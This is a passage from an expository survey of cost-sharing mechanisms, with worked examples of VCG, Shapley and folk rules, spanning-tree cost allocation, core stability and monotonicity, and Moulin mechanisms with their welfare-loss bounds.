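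The fees in the first two cases add up to 2, and the fees in the two mixed cases add up to 0. But both sums contain the same four fees: what each user owes when the other reports 5 and when the other reports 0. So no fees can work, even if some are negative, meaning that users are paid.

One way around the theorem is to require a weaker form of truthfulness. Groves and John Ledyard designed a mechanism for public goods in which the budget balances and honest answers form a Nash equilibrium. Each person then does best by answering honestly if the others do too, but not necessarily otherwise. Green and colleagues call this a crucial breakthrough, but point out that people have to find the equilibrium through repeated adjustments, which they might manipulate. Another option is to give up some social efficiency to cover the cost.

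### Who covers the deficit

Someone must cover VCG's deficit, and Moulin and Shenker suggest a public authority. If taxpayers cover the waterworks' 2.5 million deficit, the project still creates 1.5 million of surplus, so it is worthwhile unless each dollar of tax does more than 60 cents of damage.

Green and colleagues found that the imbalance can be negligible in large groups. They studied yes-or-no decisions about a project that costs nothing but benefits some people and harms others. In their version of the mechanism, people pay only if their report changes the decision, and the payment equals the harm that change does to everyone else. The mechanism therefore collects money and never needs a subsidy.

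When gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected total collected from N people is about 0.2√N times the standard deviation. For 10,000 people, that is 20 standard deviations, or 0.002 of a standard deviation per person. If the authority returns the money in equal shares, telling the exact truth is no longer each person's best strategy, but the best answer approaches the truth as the group grows. Larger groups help less with shared facilities. On the broadcast link, extra viewers reduce each person's share of the 12-dollar deficit, but the network still recovers none of its cost.

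### Are the charges fair?

Under VCG, a town's charge can change for reasons unrelated to its own costs or needs. If the value of water to C rises from 9 million to 12 million dollars, C's charge stays at 7.5 million, but B's falls from 4 million to 3 million because C is now worth serving even without B. A defender can reply that B's charge still measures exactly what including B costs the others. That principle is consistent, though it may be hard to explain to residents.

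Moulin and Shenker object that the designer cannot take other claims into account, such as one town's earlier contribution to the project. Once the designer insists on truthfulness and social efficiency, the reports and the cost function determine every charge.

Poverty raises a more serious problem. A may be willing to pay only 1 million dollars for water because it is poor, not because it has plenty. VCG would then leave A out, since including it costs 2 million. The usual reply is to give A money and let it decide whether to spend it on water. This is a good argument if someone makes the transfer, but otherwise the water charge may be the only practical way to help A, and the case for judging the charge only as a price is much weaker.

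### When users coordinate their answers

Under a truthful rule, no user can gain by lying alone, but a group can still gain by lying together. If the three towns agree to report 20 million dollars each, their combined bill falls from 13.5 to 11 million. They all get water either way, so whoever covers the deficit has to pay the 2.5 million difference.

Sometimes users can even lie to get a service that isn't worth providing to them. In another example from Moulin and Shenker, it costs 3 to serve any one of three users, 5 to serve two and 6 to serve all three. The service is worth 4 to the first user and 1.20 to each of the others. If everyone is honest, only the first user gets it and pays 3. If the other two both claim a value of 4, all three get it for 1 each. All of them are better off, but the total surplus falls from 1 to 0.40 and the banker has to cover a deficit of 3.

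This trick requires trust, because if only one of the two lies, the liar pays 1.80 for something worth 1.20. Feigenbaum and colleagues argue that viewers of a broadcast are independent and have little reason to cooperate. The danger seems greater for a few neighbouring towns whose officials meet regularly. Green and colleagues acknowledge that groups could manipulate the mechanism but don't address the problem. Moulin and Shenker consider the problem one of the main reasons to prefer mechanisms that cover their cost, because some of these also resist lying by groups.

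VCG has a practical advantage in broadcast networks. Feigenbaum and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates all the charges with only two messages per link. Their evidence suggests that for a mechanism based on Shapley charges, the total number of messages grows with the square of the network's size.

### Shapley payments as incentives

Asking for values is harder when a platform constantly deals with millions of people. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) consider VCG-type schemes often impractical at that scale and study simpler rules, though for dividing a reward instead of a cost. In their model, a platform has a fixed budget to pay contributors, such as video makers, who have private costs and decide for themselves whether to take part. The value the contributors create together is submodular.

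An obvious rule divides the budget in proportion to the participants' Shapley values. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this rule may have no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no stable set of definite decisions to join or stay out. Their counterexample has four contributors. In one version, the budget is $1,000 and their costs are about $250, $167, $200 and $333. The third always wants to take part, but the others can keep changing their decisions in a repeating cycle.

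| Taking part | Next move | Mover's payment if taking part | Mover's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 | 2 joins | $173 | $167 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 leaves | $244 | $250 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 joins | $342 | $333 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 leaves | $158 | $167 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 joins | $256 | $250 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 4 leaves | $327 | $333 |

After the last move, only 1 and 3 remain and the cycle can start again. In every other possible group, someone also wants to join or leave. Similar examples exist even when each contributor's cost is a tiny fraction of the budget.

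Paying for marginal contributions avoids this. Each contributor gets a share of the budget equal to the share of the total value that would be lost without them. These payments never exceed the budget, but may leave some of it unspent. If every contributor's cost is below the budget, a pure Nash equilibrium exists. The best value the budget could buy is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times the value in any such equilibrium, where λ is the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. When λ = 0.1, this ratio is about 2.11. No deterministic rule that doesn't use private costs can guarantee a ratio below 2.

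The Shapley rule does better if we look at averages instead of stable decisions. Anagnostides and colleagues also consider *coarse correlated equilibria*, patterns of behaviour in which nobody would gain on average by switching to one fixed choice. People can approach such patterns by learning from experience. For these patterns, both rules have a guarantee of 2/(1 − 2λ) when λ is below one half, or 2.5 for λ = 0.1. Contributors may keep joining and leaving under Shapley payments, but the average value still meets this guarantee.

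The cycle arises because the platform divides a fixed budget in proportion to Shapley values, so it doesn't show that Shapley charges themselves make cost sharing unstable. If the platform paid each contributor their actual Shapley value, every profitable move would raise Hart and Mas-Colell's potential minus the participants' total cost. That quantity can't rise forever when there are finitely many groups, so the contributors would eventually run out of profitable moves.

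## Can a rule be stable and also respond sensibly to changes in cost?

Cost estimates change when builders hit rock, a contractor raises its price or an engineer finds a shorter route for a pipe, and the towns then have to apply their rule to the new figures. *Cost monotonicity* is the modest requirement that a town's charge must not fall when costs rise for some of the coalitions that contain the town and stay the same for all other coalitions. Without it, a town could gain by letting its own costs grow.

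The Shapley value is monotone in this sense. Each of A's marginal costs is the cost of a group with A minus the cost of the same group without A. If only groups that contain A have become more expensive, the first cost may have risen, but the second hasn't changed. So none of A's marginal costs has fallen, and neither has their average, which is A's share. Equal division is monotone too, because everyone pays a fixed fraction of the total. But neither rule always gives a division in the core.

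### An overrun that lowers a bill

Young uses figures for navigation, flood control and power at the Tennessee Valley Authority to show how an ordinary method can fail. Suppose an overrun raises the cost of the joint project from $515 million to $518 million, while the cost of every smaller project stays the same. The three purposes then pay these extra amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
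| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | +1.21 | +1.96 | −0.17 |
| Nucleolus | +0.75 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Shapley value | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Under the engineers' method, the overrun lowers power's total charge. It adds $3 million to each purpose's separable cost, so these costs rise by $9 million in total and the remainder shrinks by $6 million. Power had been paying 64% of the remainder, and its payment toward the remainder falls by slightly more than the $3 million added to its separable cost.

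The Shapley value splits the overrun equally, because each purpose comes last in a third of the orders. But its charges were already outside the core before the overrun. At $515 million, navigation and power together pay $380.1 million, although they could have built their own project for $378.8 million. The other two rules stay in the core.

The nucleolus does well in this example but not in general. *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, by Izquierdo and Rafels, cites a result by Hokari that an overrun can lower somebody's nucleolus charge once there are four participants, even if costs are submodular. The version of the nucleolus that compares savings per member avoids this. According to Young, it splits any change in the total cost equally and still picks from the core whenever the core is non-empty. So a rule can be both stable and monotone if only the total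 cost can change, but the two requirements conflict when the costs of smaller groups change as well.

### Young's impossibility theorem

In 1985, Young proved that with five or more participants, a rule that always picks from the core when it is non-empty cannot be monotone. His proof is a single example in which the costs of five participants change.

| Group | Cost before | Cost after |
| --- | --- | --- |
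| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Young gives every other group the same cost as the cheapest listed group that contains it. Letting every other group cost 12 both before and after is simpler and leads to the same charges.

Each participant belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so adding up what those groups pay counts everyone's charge three times and gives 3 × 11 = 33. Before the change, the groups' costs also add up to 33. Since no group may pay more than its cost, each must pay exactly its cost. Only one division satisfies this. Participants 1, 2, 4 and 5 together pay 9 of the 11, so participant 3 pays 2. Participant 5 then pays 1, and the other equations give 0, 1 and 7 for participants 1, 2 and 4.

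After the change, the five costs add up to 36, again three times the total. The core still contains only one division, but it is a different one.

| Participant | Charge before | Charge after | Change under the Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | +0.35 |

Participants 2 and 4 belong to both of the groups whose costs rose, and no other cost changed, yet each of them pays 1 less. Every core rule gives this result because the core allows no other. Under the Shapley value, everyone in the four-member group whose cost rose pays more. Participant 3 pays less, which monotonicity permits because the cost of a group without participant 3 has risen.

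### Four participants are enough

Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, proved that the conflict arises with four participants, not just five. With three, however, infinitely many core rules are monotone.

Delivery vans can illustrate a short proof by Izquierdo and Rafels. A van costs 1 and has one refrigerated compartment and one dry one. Customers 1 and 2 each need a refrigerated compartment, and customers 3 and 4 each need a dry one. One customer of each kind can share a van, while any three customers, or all four, need two vans.

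Now a rival haulier offers to serve customers 1, 2 and 3 together for 1. Serving all four still costs 2, so customer 4 adds 1 to the cost and must pay 1 in the core. Customers 1 and 2 must then pay nothing, because either of them could share a van with customer 4 for 1. That leaves customer 3 to pay the other 1. The offer lowered the cost of serving customers 1, 2 and 3 together and changed no other cost. A monotone rule cannot raise customer 3's charge in response, so customer 3 must already have been paying at least 1.

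The haulier could have made the same offer to any three customers. If it leaves out customer 3, the same argument shows that customer 4 was already paying at least 1. Leaving out customer 2 shows the same for customer 1, and leaving out customer 1 shows it for customer 2. So the four customers were paying at least 4 in total for two vans that cost 2, which is impossible under budget balance.

Izquierdo and Rafels prove that the conflict remains even if a rule can produce a set of acceptable divisions instead of just one. They also quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who thought that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because of its incentives, should sometimes give up the core.

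In Young's example, the core makes monotone behaviour impossible, so it seems unfair to fault the rule. *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) therefore considers a weaker requirement, that a core rule be monotone only when both cores contain divisions that would allow it. Even this can't always be met. In the van example, a rule can stay monotone after an offer to customers 1, 2 and 3 if it charges customers 3 and 4 the full 1 each from the start. To stay monotone after an offer to customers 1, 3 and 4, it can instead charge customers 1 and 2 the full 1 each from the start, but it can't do both.

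Arin leaves open whether some core rule satisfies an even weaker condition, but shows that neither version of the nucleolus does. In one of his examples, six participants divide a saving of 10, and the per-member version gives participant 1 a saving of 5. When the total saving rises to 12 and one group of five that includes participant 1 can save 8 instead of 4, participant 1's saving falls to 4.10.

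The other way to avoid the conflict is to consider a narrower class of problems. If costs are submodular both before and after the change, the Shapley value is monotone and in the core. There is also no conflict for some networks whose costs are not submodular.

### Connecting everyone to one source

Suppose several villages want to connect to one source, such as a reservoir, and don't mind whether their water comes directly or through another village. The cheapest network that connects them all is a *minimum-cost spanning tree*. It contains no loops, because a link in a loop could be removed without cutting off any village. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2021) review the ways to divide its cost. In their example with three villages, the possible links cost the following amounts.

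| | Source | Village 1 | Village 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Village 1 | 12 | | |
| Village 2 | 15 | 4 | |
| Village 3 | 20 | 6 | 8 |

The cheapest tree links village 1 to the source and the other two villages to village 1, at a total cost of 12 + 4 + 6 = 22. In the usual version of the game, a coalition can run pipes only through its own members' land. Connecting villages 1, 2 and 3 separately then costs 12, 15 and 20, respectively. Connecting villages 1 and 2 together costs 16, villages 1 and 3 cost 18, and villages 2 and 3 cost 23. These costs aren't submodular, because adding village 1 lowers the cost for village 3 alone by 2 but lowers the cost for villages 2 and 3 together by only 1.

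Under the rule Charles Bird proposed in 1976, each village pays for the first link on its path to the source, so the charges are 12, 4 and 6.

Bird's rule always gives an allocation in the core, so spanning-tree problems never have an empty core. For any coalition, we can build the cheapest tree for its members alone, then add the link that each outsider pays for under Bird's rule. Every outsider's path then leads to the source or to a member of the coalition, so everyone is connected. This network costs at least as much as the cheapest tree for everyone, whose cost equals the sum of everyone's Bird charges. Subtracting the outsiders' charges from both sides shows that the coalition's members together pay no more than their stand-alone cost.

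*Kar's rule*, from 2002, is the Shapley value of the coalition costs. It charges the villages 3.5, 7.5 and 11. Village 1 pays much less than under Bird's rule because the other two villages benefit from its location.

The *folk rule* also uses the Shapley value, but it first reduces the costs of the links as far as possible without making the cheapest tree any cheaper. For each pair of places, one looks at the path between them in the tree and replaces the cost of their direct link with the cost of the dearest link on that path. In the example:

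- The path from the source to village 2 has links costing 12 and 4, so the direct link falls from 15 to 12.
- The path from the source to village 3 has links costing 12 and 6, so the direct link falls from 20 to 12.
- The path from village 2 to village 3 has links costing 4 and 6, so the direct link falls from 8 to 6.

The result is the *irreducible form* of the problem. Connecting any one village alone now costs 12, connecting villages 1 and 2 together still costs 16, and connecting either of the other pairs costs 18. Under the Shapley value of these costs, villages 1 and 2 pay 7 each and village 3 pays 8.

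Aarts and Driessen proved in 1993 that the reduced coalition costs are always submodular. The Shapley value of those costs is therefore in the core of the reduced problem. Each coalition's actual cost is at least its reduced cost, and the total is the same in both problems, so the folk charges are in the core of the original problem too.

### When a link gets dearer

In a network, a cost increase usually starts with a link rather than a coalition, and one link can affect the costs of many coalitions. If the cost of the link between the source and village 1 rises from 12 to 16, the cheapest tree reaches the source through village 2 instead and costs 25.

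| Rule | Charges before | Charges after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 12, 4, 6 | 4, 15, 6 |
| Kar | 3.5, 7.5, 11 | 7, 7, 11 |
| Folk | 7, 7, 8 | 8, 8, 9 |

Under Bird's rule, village 1 saves 8 because its own link to the source has become more expensive. *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* (2023) points out that participants can also lower their charges under this rule by cutting links. If village 1 refused to allow a pipe from the source, it would pay 4 instead of 12, although the network would cost 3 more.

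Under Kar's rule, the villages at the ends of a link never pay less when that link becomes more expensive. This follows from the cost monotonicity of the Shapley value. But other villages can pay less, and here village 2 pays 0.5 less because the cheapest route to the source now goes through it.

Under the folk rule, nobody pays less when a link becomes more expensive. We can see why by dividing the cost of the links into layers of 1, from the bottom up. A link that costs 4 costs 1 in each of the first four layers and is free in higher layers. Villages joined by free links form a cluster. In each layer, every cluster without a free path to the source needs one more link, and its members split the cost of 1 equally. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga describe this construction, which builds on work by Norde and colleagues and by Branzei and colleagues.

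| Layers | Clusters | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | Each village by itself | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | Villages 1 and 2 together, village 3 by itself | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 to 12 | All three villages together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 12 | All connected to the source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If a link's cost rises, it becomes free only in a higher layer. In the layers between the old one and the new one, a cluster may split into smaller clusters or lose its free path to the source. Either way, its members pay at least as much as before.

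### When someone joins

When another village joins, no existing member pays more under the folk rule, because in each layer the newcomer can only make clusters larger or give them a free path to the source. In the example, villages 1 and 2 would pay 8 each without village 3, and they pay 7 each with it.

Under Bird's rule, a new village's arrival can raise an existing village's charge. Suppose that village 1 can connect to the source for 5, village 2 can do so for 6, and a link between them costs 3. Bird's rule charges them 5 and 3, respectively. A third village then arrives, which can connect to the source for 4.5, to village 2 for 4 and to village 1 for 10. The cheapest tree now runs from the source to village 3, then to village 2 and finally to village 1. Village 2's charge rises from 3 to 4, while village 1's falls from 5 to 3. Under the folk rule, each existing village's charge would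 fall from 4 to 3.67.

Kar's rule can fail in the same way, and it can also leave the core. Suppose that free pipes already run in a ring from the source through villages 1, 2 and 3 and back to the source, so connecting all three costs nothing. Every other link costs 6. Village 2 would cost 6 to connect alone, because it can't use the ring without one of its neighbours. Kar's rule charges village 2 a total of 2 and pays 1 to each of the others. Villages 1 and 2 together therefore pay 1 for a connection they could have had for nothing. Without village 3, village 2 could connect for free only through village 1, and village 1 would have received 3, so the arrival of village 3 costs village 1 a total of 2.

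| Property | Bird | Kar | Folk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always in the core | Yes | No | Yes |
| A village never gains when one of its own links gets dearer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody ever gains when a link gets dearer | No | No | Yes |
| A newcomer never raises anyone's charge | No | No | Yes |

The folk rule's success doesn't contradict Young's theorem. In the van example, one group's cost changed while every other cost stayed the same. In spanning-tree problems, costs can change only through the costs of links, and a rule can evidently respond sensibly to those changes while staying in the core.

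### What the folk rule leaves out

The main objection to the folk rule is that it discards too much information. Suppose that the direct links from the source to villages 2 and 3 cost 100 each instead of 15 and 20. Village 1 is now far more valuable to its neighbours, who would have to pay 108 without it. Yet the folk charges are still 7, 7 and 8, because the cheapest tree hasn't changed.

This is unavoidable for any rule under which nobody pays less when a link gets more expensive. If the link is outside the cheapest tree, the total bill stays the same. Since nobody can pay less, nobody can pay more either, so every charge stays the same. Under such a rule, the costs of unbuilt links can therefore affect the charges only by determining which tree is cheapest.

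Christian Trudeau proposed a milder reduction in 2012. He lowers a link's cost only if its two ends lie on a loop of cheaper links, and the new cost is that of the loop's most expensive link. He requires a loop because it offers two separate routes, so no single village in between is indispensable. In the original example, the source and village 3 lie on a loop through villages 1 and 2 with links costing 12, 6, 8 and 15. The direct link between them therefore falls from 20 to 15, and no other cost changes. Trudeau's *cycle-complete rule* takes the Shapley value of the resulting costs and charges 4.33, 8.33 and 9.33.

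These charges are in the core, and they give village 1 credit for its location. But the rule no longer prevents every perverse change. If the cost of the link from the source to village 1 rises to 16, the villages pay 7.67, 7.67 and 9.67, so village 2 pays 0.67 less than before.

A rule can also give a village a very large credit for its location. When the direct links to villages 2 and 3 cost 100 each, no suitable loop exists, and Trudeau's rule gives the same charges as Kar's. Villages 2 and 3 pay 36.67 and 37.67, and village 1 receives 52.33 for letting the others run their pipes through it. No group overpays, since villages 2 and 3 would have to pay even more without village 1, but it is hard to see this as a fair way to divide a bill of 22.

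The key question is whether a village owns the right of way through its land. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin studied a version of the game in which a coalition may pass through other villages if it pays for the links it uses. Villages 2 and 3 could then connect for 22 without village 1's consent, and the Shapley value would charge the three villages 4, 8 and 10. They would pay the same amounts if the villages using each link split its cost equally. Village 1 still pays the least, but it can't charge the others for passing through its land. Which version fits depends on property law, not on the formula for dividing costs.

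### What is hard to compute

Finding the cheapest tree is easy, even for very large networks. One can add links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would complete a loop, and then read Bird's charges off the tree. Ando and Kato showed in 2010 that the time to compute the folk charges grows only with the square of the number of villages.

Other tasks are much harder. Naming one group that overpays is enough to prove that a division is outside the core, and anyone can check the claim by computing that group's cheapest tree. But there are exponentially many groups to search. Faigle and colleagues proved in 1997 that deciding whether a given division is in the core is coNP-hard, which means that no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. They later proved that the nucleolus is NP-hard to compute. Kar's charges are also hard to compute exactly, even if every link costs 0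 or 1.

The core also contains some very unequal divisions. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (Gangam, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes villages along a single line of pipe, each one unit of cost beyond the last. Charging the whole bill to the farthest village is in the core, because that village can't reach the source without the others. Gangam and colleagues would prefer core divisions that maximize the smallest charge or minimize the largest, but they prove these are NP-hard to find. They give a polynomial-time method to find the best divisions within a more tractable part of the core.

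Checking whether a division is in the core may be easier on real networks than in the worst case. Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop (2026), in *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games*, investigate which restrictions make this check practical. The problem stays hard even if no place has more than three possible links, if all link costs and charges are either 0 or 1, or if the map is almost free of crossing links.

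Other restrictions do make the check easier. If the possible links already form a tree, the check takes time proportional to the size of the network. If there are only a few more links than a tree needs, the problem can be reduced to one whose size depends only on the number of extra links, and then solved by search. The check is also manageable in a large network if only a few villages pay anything, because the running time grows exponentially only with the number of villages that pay. A rural water system with a few alternative routes may well meet one of these conditions, but a dense city network may not.

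One can estimate Kar's charges by averaging marginal costs over random orders of arrival, but it is difficult to guarantee a small percentage error. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (Jimbo and Matsui, 2026) gives an example with two villages. Connecting the first to the source costs 1, connecting the second costs 4, and a link between them costs 2. The Shapley charges are 0 and 3. An estimate within 5% of 0 has to be exactly 0, which sampling can't guarantee because the first village's marginal cost is 1 in one order and −1 in the other.

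Jimbo and Matsui solve this by estimating savings instead of charges. Both villages in the example save 1. A village's Shapley saving is zero only if it never saves anything for any group. This is quick to check, because it happens when the village's link to every other village costs at least as much as either village's link to the source. After removing such villages, their method estimates the remaining savings to within any chosen percentage, with high probability, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network and the accuracy required.

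However, the guarantee doesn't apply to the bills. If a village would pay 100 alone and saves 99, its charge is 1, so a 1% error in the saving could almost double the charge or almost eliminate it.

### When small changes in cost should have small effects

A monotone rule never moves a charge in the wrong direction, but the size of a change matters too. Suppose the link from the source to village 1 costs 14.99. Under Bird's rule, village 1 pays 14.99 and village 2 pays 4. If a surveyor revises the link's estimated cost to 15.01, the tree switches to the route through village 2, so village 1 pays 4 and village 2 pays 15. The revision of 0.02 moves about 11 from village 1's bill to village 2's, which would give village 2 a strong reason to dispute the survey.

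Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, study rules that avoid such jumps. A rule has *Lipschitz constant* L if

total change in charges ≤ L × total change in link costs,

where both totals count increases and decreases alike. Bird's rule has no such constant, because one can make the revision in the example as small as one likes. Kumabe and Yoshida prove that Kar's rule has a constant of 2, so its charges are stable even though they are hard to compute exactly.

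They also construct a rule that is quick to compute and has a bounded constant, but it may charge a coalition up to four times its stand-alone cost. The rule rounds link costs to a scale on which each step doubles the cost, then divides them among the clusters that form as links are added. It averages over different starting points for the scale so that no single rounding threshold causes a jump.

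The folk rule does better on both counts. Its charges are exactly in the core, and it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant is 1 because when one link becomes more expensive, the cost of the cheapest tree rises by at most the same amount. No one's charge falls under the folk rule, so the individual increases add up to exactly the increase in the total. The same argument works in reverse when a link becomes cheaper, and any larger revision can be treated as a series of changes to single links.

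In other problems, core rules can't avoid large jumps. Kumabe and Yoshida consider members of a tennis club who form pairs to win prize money. Suppose 101 members stand in a row and only neighbours can win a prize, worth 1 to each pair. The only division in the core gives 1 to each of the 50 members in even positions and nothing to the rest. Now suppose the pairs at the two ends of the row can no longer win anything. The members in odd positions, apart from those at the ends, are now the scarcer side and get 1 each, while everyone else gets nothing. The pairs' possible winnings have fallen by 2 in total, but 99 members have each gained or lost 1. The Shapley value can also become more sensitive as such a club grows, since its Lipschitz constant for pairing problems increases at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of members.

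## How much welfare is lost when willingness to pay is private?

Under VCG, all three towns get water, but their payments fall 2.5 million dollars short of the 16 million cost. A provider without outside money needs a truthful mechanism whose charges cover the cost. The impossibility theorem implies that such a mechanism will sometimes serve a group that does not maximize total welfare.

### Offering shares and letting people refuse

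Hervé Moulin devised the standard method. Users first report what they are willing to pay. The mechanism calculates each user's share as if all of them will be served, removes anyone who reported less than their share, and recalculates the shares for those who remain. It repeats this until everyone left has reported at least their share.

Suppose again that water is worth 3 million dollars to A, 5.5 million to B and 9 million to C, and that the mechanism uses Shapley shares.

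| Round | Towns still in | Shares | Who refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | 3.5, 5 and 7.5 | A |
| 2 | B and C | 6 and 8 | B |
| 3 | C | 10 | C |

Nobody gets water, and the towns lose the whole surplus of 1.5 million. B and C would both have accepted their first offers, but A was willing to pay half a million less than its share, and its departure raised their shares.

Rising shares cause this collapse, but they also prevent towns from gaining by lying about their values. Suppose the mechanism used equal shares instead, and water were worth 5.2 million to A, 7 million to B and 5 million to C. A and C would refuse the first offer of 5.33 million, and B would then refuse to pay 8 million alone. If A claimed a value of 5.4 million, only C would drop out. A and B would then pay 5 million each, and A would gain 0.2 million by lying.

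Shares that never fall as people leave are called *cross-monotonic*. The folk rule has this property because a newcomer never raises anyone's charge. Shapley shares have it whenever costs are submodular. With cross-monotonic shares, the offers to each user can only rise, so a user does best to stay in until the offer exceeds the service's real value to them, which is what happens if they report that value honestly.

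The same property prevents users from gaining by collusion, as Moulin and Shenker show. Suppose some users lie together and none of them ends up worse off. If the mechanism served everyone who gets the service with honest reports together with everyone who gets it after the lie, nobody's share would exceed the real value of the service to them, because shares never rise as a group grows. With honest reports, the mechanism would therefore never have removed any of these people. So the lie cannot have brought in anyone new, and those who still get the service pay at least as much as before, which means nobody has gained.

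This argument applies only if colluders don't pay each other. If A reported 3.5 million in the first example, all three towns would get water. A would lose 0.5 million, B would gain 0.5 million and C 1.5 million. C could compensate A and still gain, and the collusion would recover the entire lost surplus.

Moulin also proved a converse for submodular costs. If a budget-balanced mechanism resists group lies, never pays users, never charges them more than they report and always serves someone who reports a high enough value, its users get the same gains as under some cross-monotonic sharing method. The designer can still choose among such methods, including Shapley shares and Dutta–Ray charges. Another option is to rank the towns by seniority, so that the most senior town pays only what it adds to the cost of serving the others.

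### Measuring the loss

The obvious way to score a mechanism is by the percentage of the available surplus that it is guaranteed to achieve. That percentage is zero for every truthful mechanism that covers the cost of the service and never collects more than some fixed multiple of that cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof by Feigenbaum and co-authors that holds even for very simple cost functions. For some values, each such mechanism serves nobody although serving somebody would create a surplus. The difficult cases are those where the service is worth barely more than it costs.

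Roughgarden and Sundararajan instead use *social cost*, which is the cost of serving the chosen group plus the value of the service to everyone left out. For the towns, the social cost is 16 million if everyone is served, 14 + 3 = 17 million if only B and C are served, and 17.5 million if nobody is served. The social cost and the surplus always add to the total value, so the plan with the lowest social cost also has the highest surplus.

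The mechanism's social cost is only 1.09 times the lowest possible, although it wastes all of the surplus. The ratio therefore needs careful reading. It comes from a guarantee of the form

surplus lost ≤ ρ × cost of serving the best group,

which also implies that the social cost is at most ρ + 1 times the minimum. For the towns, the loss of 1.5 million is about 9% of the 16 million cost.

### Adding up the shares people refuse

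A single number determines the best value of ρ for most Moulin mechanisms. To find it, users are added to a group one at a time, and each user's share is recorded on arrival, when only that user and the earlier arrivals are present. A sharing method is *α-summable* if, for every group and every order of arrival, these shares add up to at most α times the cost of serving the group.

If the towns arrive in the order C, B, A, their Shapley shares on arrival are 10, 6 and 3.5 million, which add up to 19.5 million, or 1.22 times the cost. If each town's value is just below its share on arrival, A refuses to pay 3.5 million, B then refuses 6 million and C then refuses 10 million, so the towns lose a surplus of almost 3.5 million. The same construction works for any sharing method that never sets a share of zero, so the method's loss can come arbitrarily close to α − 1 times the cost.

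Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the loss can't be larger. Each member of the best group whom the mechanism removes has refused a share calculated for a group that included all the members not yet removed, and possibly some outsiders. Without the outsiders, that share would have been at least as high. Now suppose the best group's members arrive one at a time, first those who stay in and then the removed members in reverse order of removal. Each removed member's value is below its share on arrival, and the remaining members' final payments are no higher than their shares on arrival. So the removed members' values and the remaining members' payments add up to at most α times the cost of the best group. Outsiders who get the service don't add to the loss, since none pays more than the service is worth to them. Subtracting the cost of the best group leaves a loss of at most α − 1 times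 that cost.

Shapley shares have a convenient feature: their sum is the same for every order of arrival. Each share is the difference between the potentials of two groups, so the sum is the potential of the full group, which is 19.5 million for the towns. We can therefore average over random orders. The user in position ℓ pays, on average, 1/ℓ of the expected cost of the first ℓ arrivals, because each of them is equally likely to have arrived last. That cost is at most the cost of the whole group, so the shares of k users add up to at most

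(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) × cost = H(k) × cost.

When costs are submodular, the welfare lost under the Shapley mechanism is at most H(k) − 1 times the cost of serving the group that maximizes welfare, where k is the number of users in that group and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

A link that costs 12 dollars however many people use it shows that this bound is tight. Suppose four users value it at just under 12, 6, 4 and 3 dollars. Split equally, the cost is 3 dollars each, which the fourth user refuses to pay. The share then rises to 4 dollars, which the third refuses, and to 6, which the second refuses. The first won't pay 12 alone. The link would have been worth almost 25 dollars to the four users, so they lose a surplus of almost 13.

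The bound grows slowly, from 1.93 times the cost for 10 users to 4.19 for 100 and 6.49 for 1,000. It is lower when serving more people costs more. For the waterworks it is 0.22 times the cost, compared with H(3) − 1 = 0.83 for a link with three users. If cost grows with the square root of the number of users, the loss is at most about equal to the cost, however many users there are.

The bound also guarantees part of the surplus when the service is worth much more than it costs. If the best plan serves 100 users and creates a surplus eight times its cost, the Shapley mechanism keeps at least about 48% of that surplus. If the surplus for those 100 users is less than 4.19 times the cost, the bound doesn't guarantee any of it.

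Estimating the Shapley shares by sampling doesn't make the mechanism less truthful, even if the estimates differ from the true shares, provided the provider draws the random orders in advance and uses the same ones in every round. This is because, with submodular costs, the shares from any single order are cross-monotonic, and so are their averages.

### Networks that can run anywhere

In the spanning-tree problems of the previous section, a coalition could use only its own members' land. If pipes can also pass through other junctions, the cheapest network is a *Steiner tree*. The cost of serving a coalition is then generally not submodular, and Shapley shares may not be cross-monotonic.

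Kamal Jain and Vijay Vazirani designed a method that works here. Its shares build up in layers, much as they do under the folk rule, and the members of each unconnected cluster split its charges equally. The charges cover the cost of the network it builds, but they can total up to twice the cost of the cheapest network. No cross-monotonic method can guarantee a smaller overcharge.

Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the surplus lost under this method is at most on the order of log² k times the cost. Their proof builds a tree from any order of arrival and shows that it costs at most about log k times as much as the cheapest network. The H(k) bound for sharing the cost of that tree adds the second factor of log k. They also show that no Moulin mechanism can improve on log² k by more than a constant factor if it covers its cost and collects at most a fixed multiple of it.

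These results describe how the loss grows, not how large it would be in a real network. With 1,000 users, the proof's constants allow a loss of more than 2,800 times the cost. They do show that Steiner trees are harder for this kind of mechanism than submodular problems, where the loss grows only like log k.

### Leaving part of the cost uncovered

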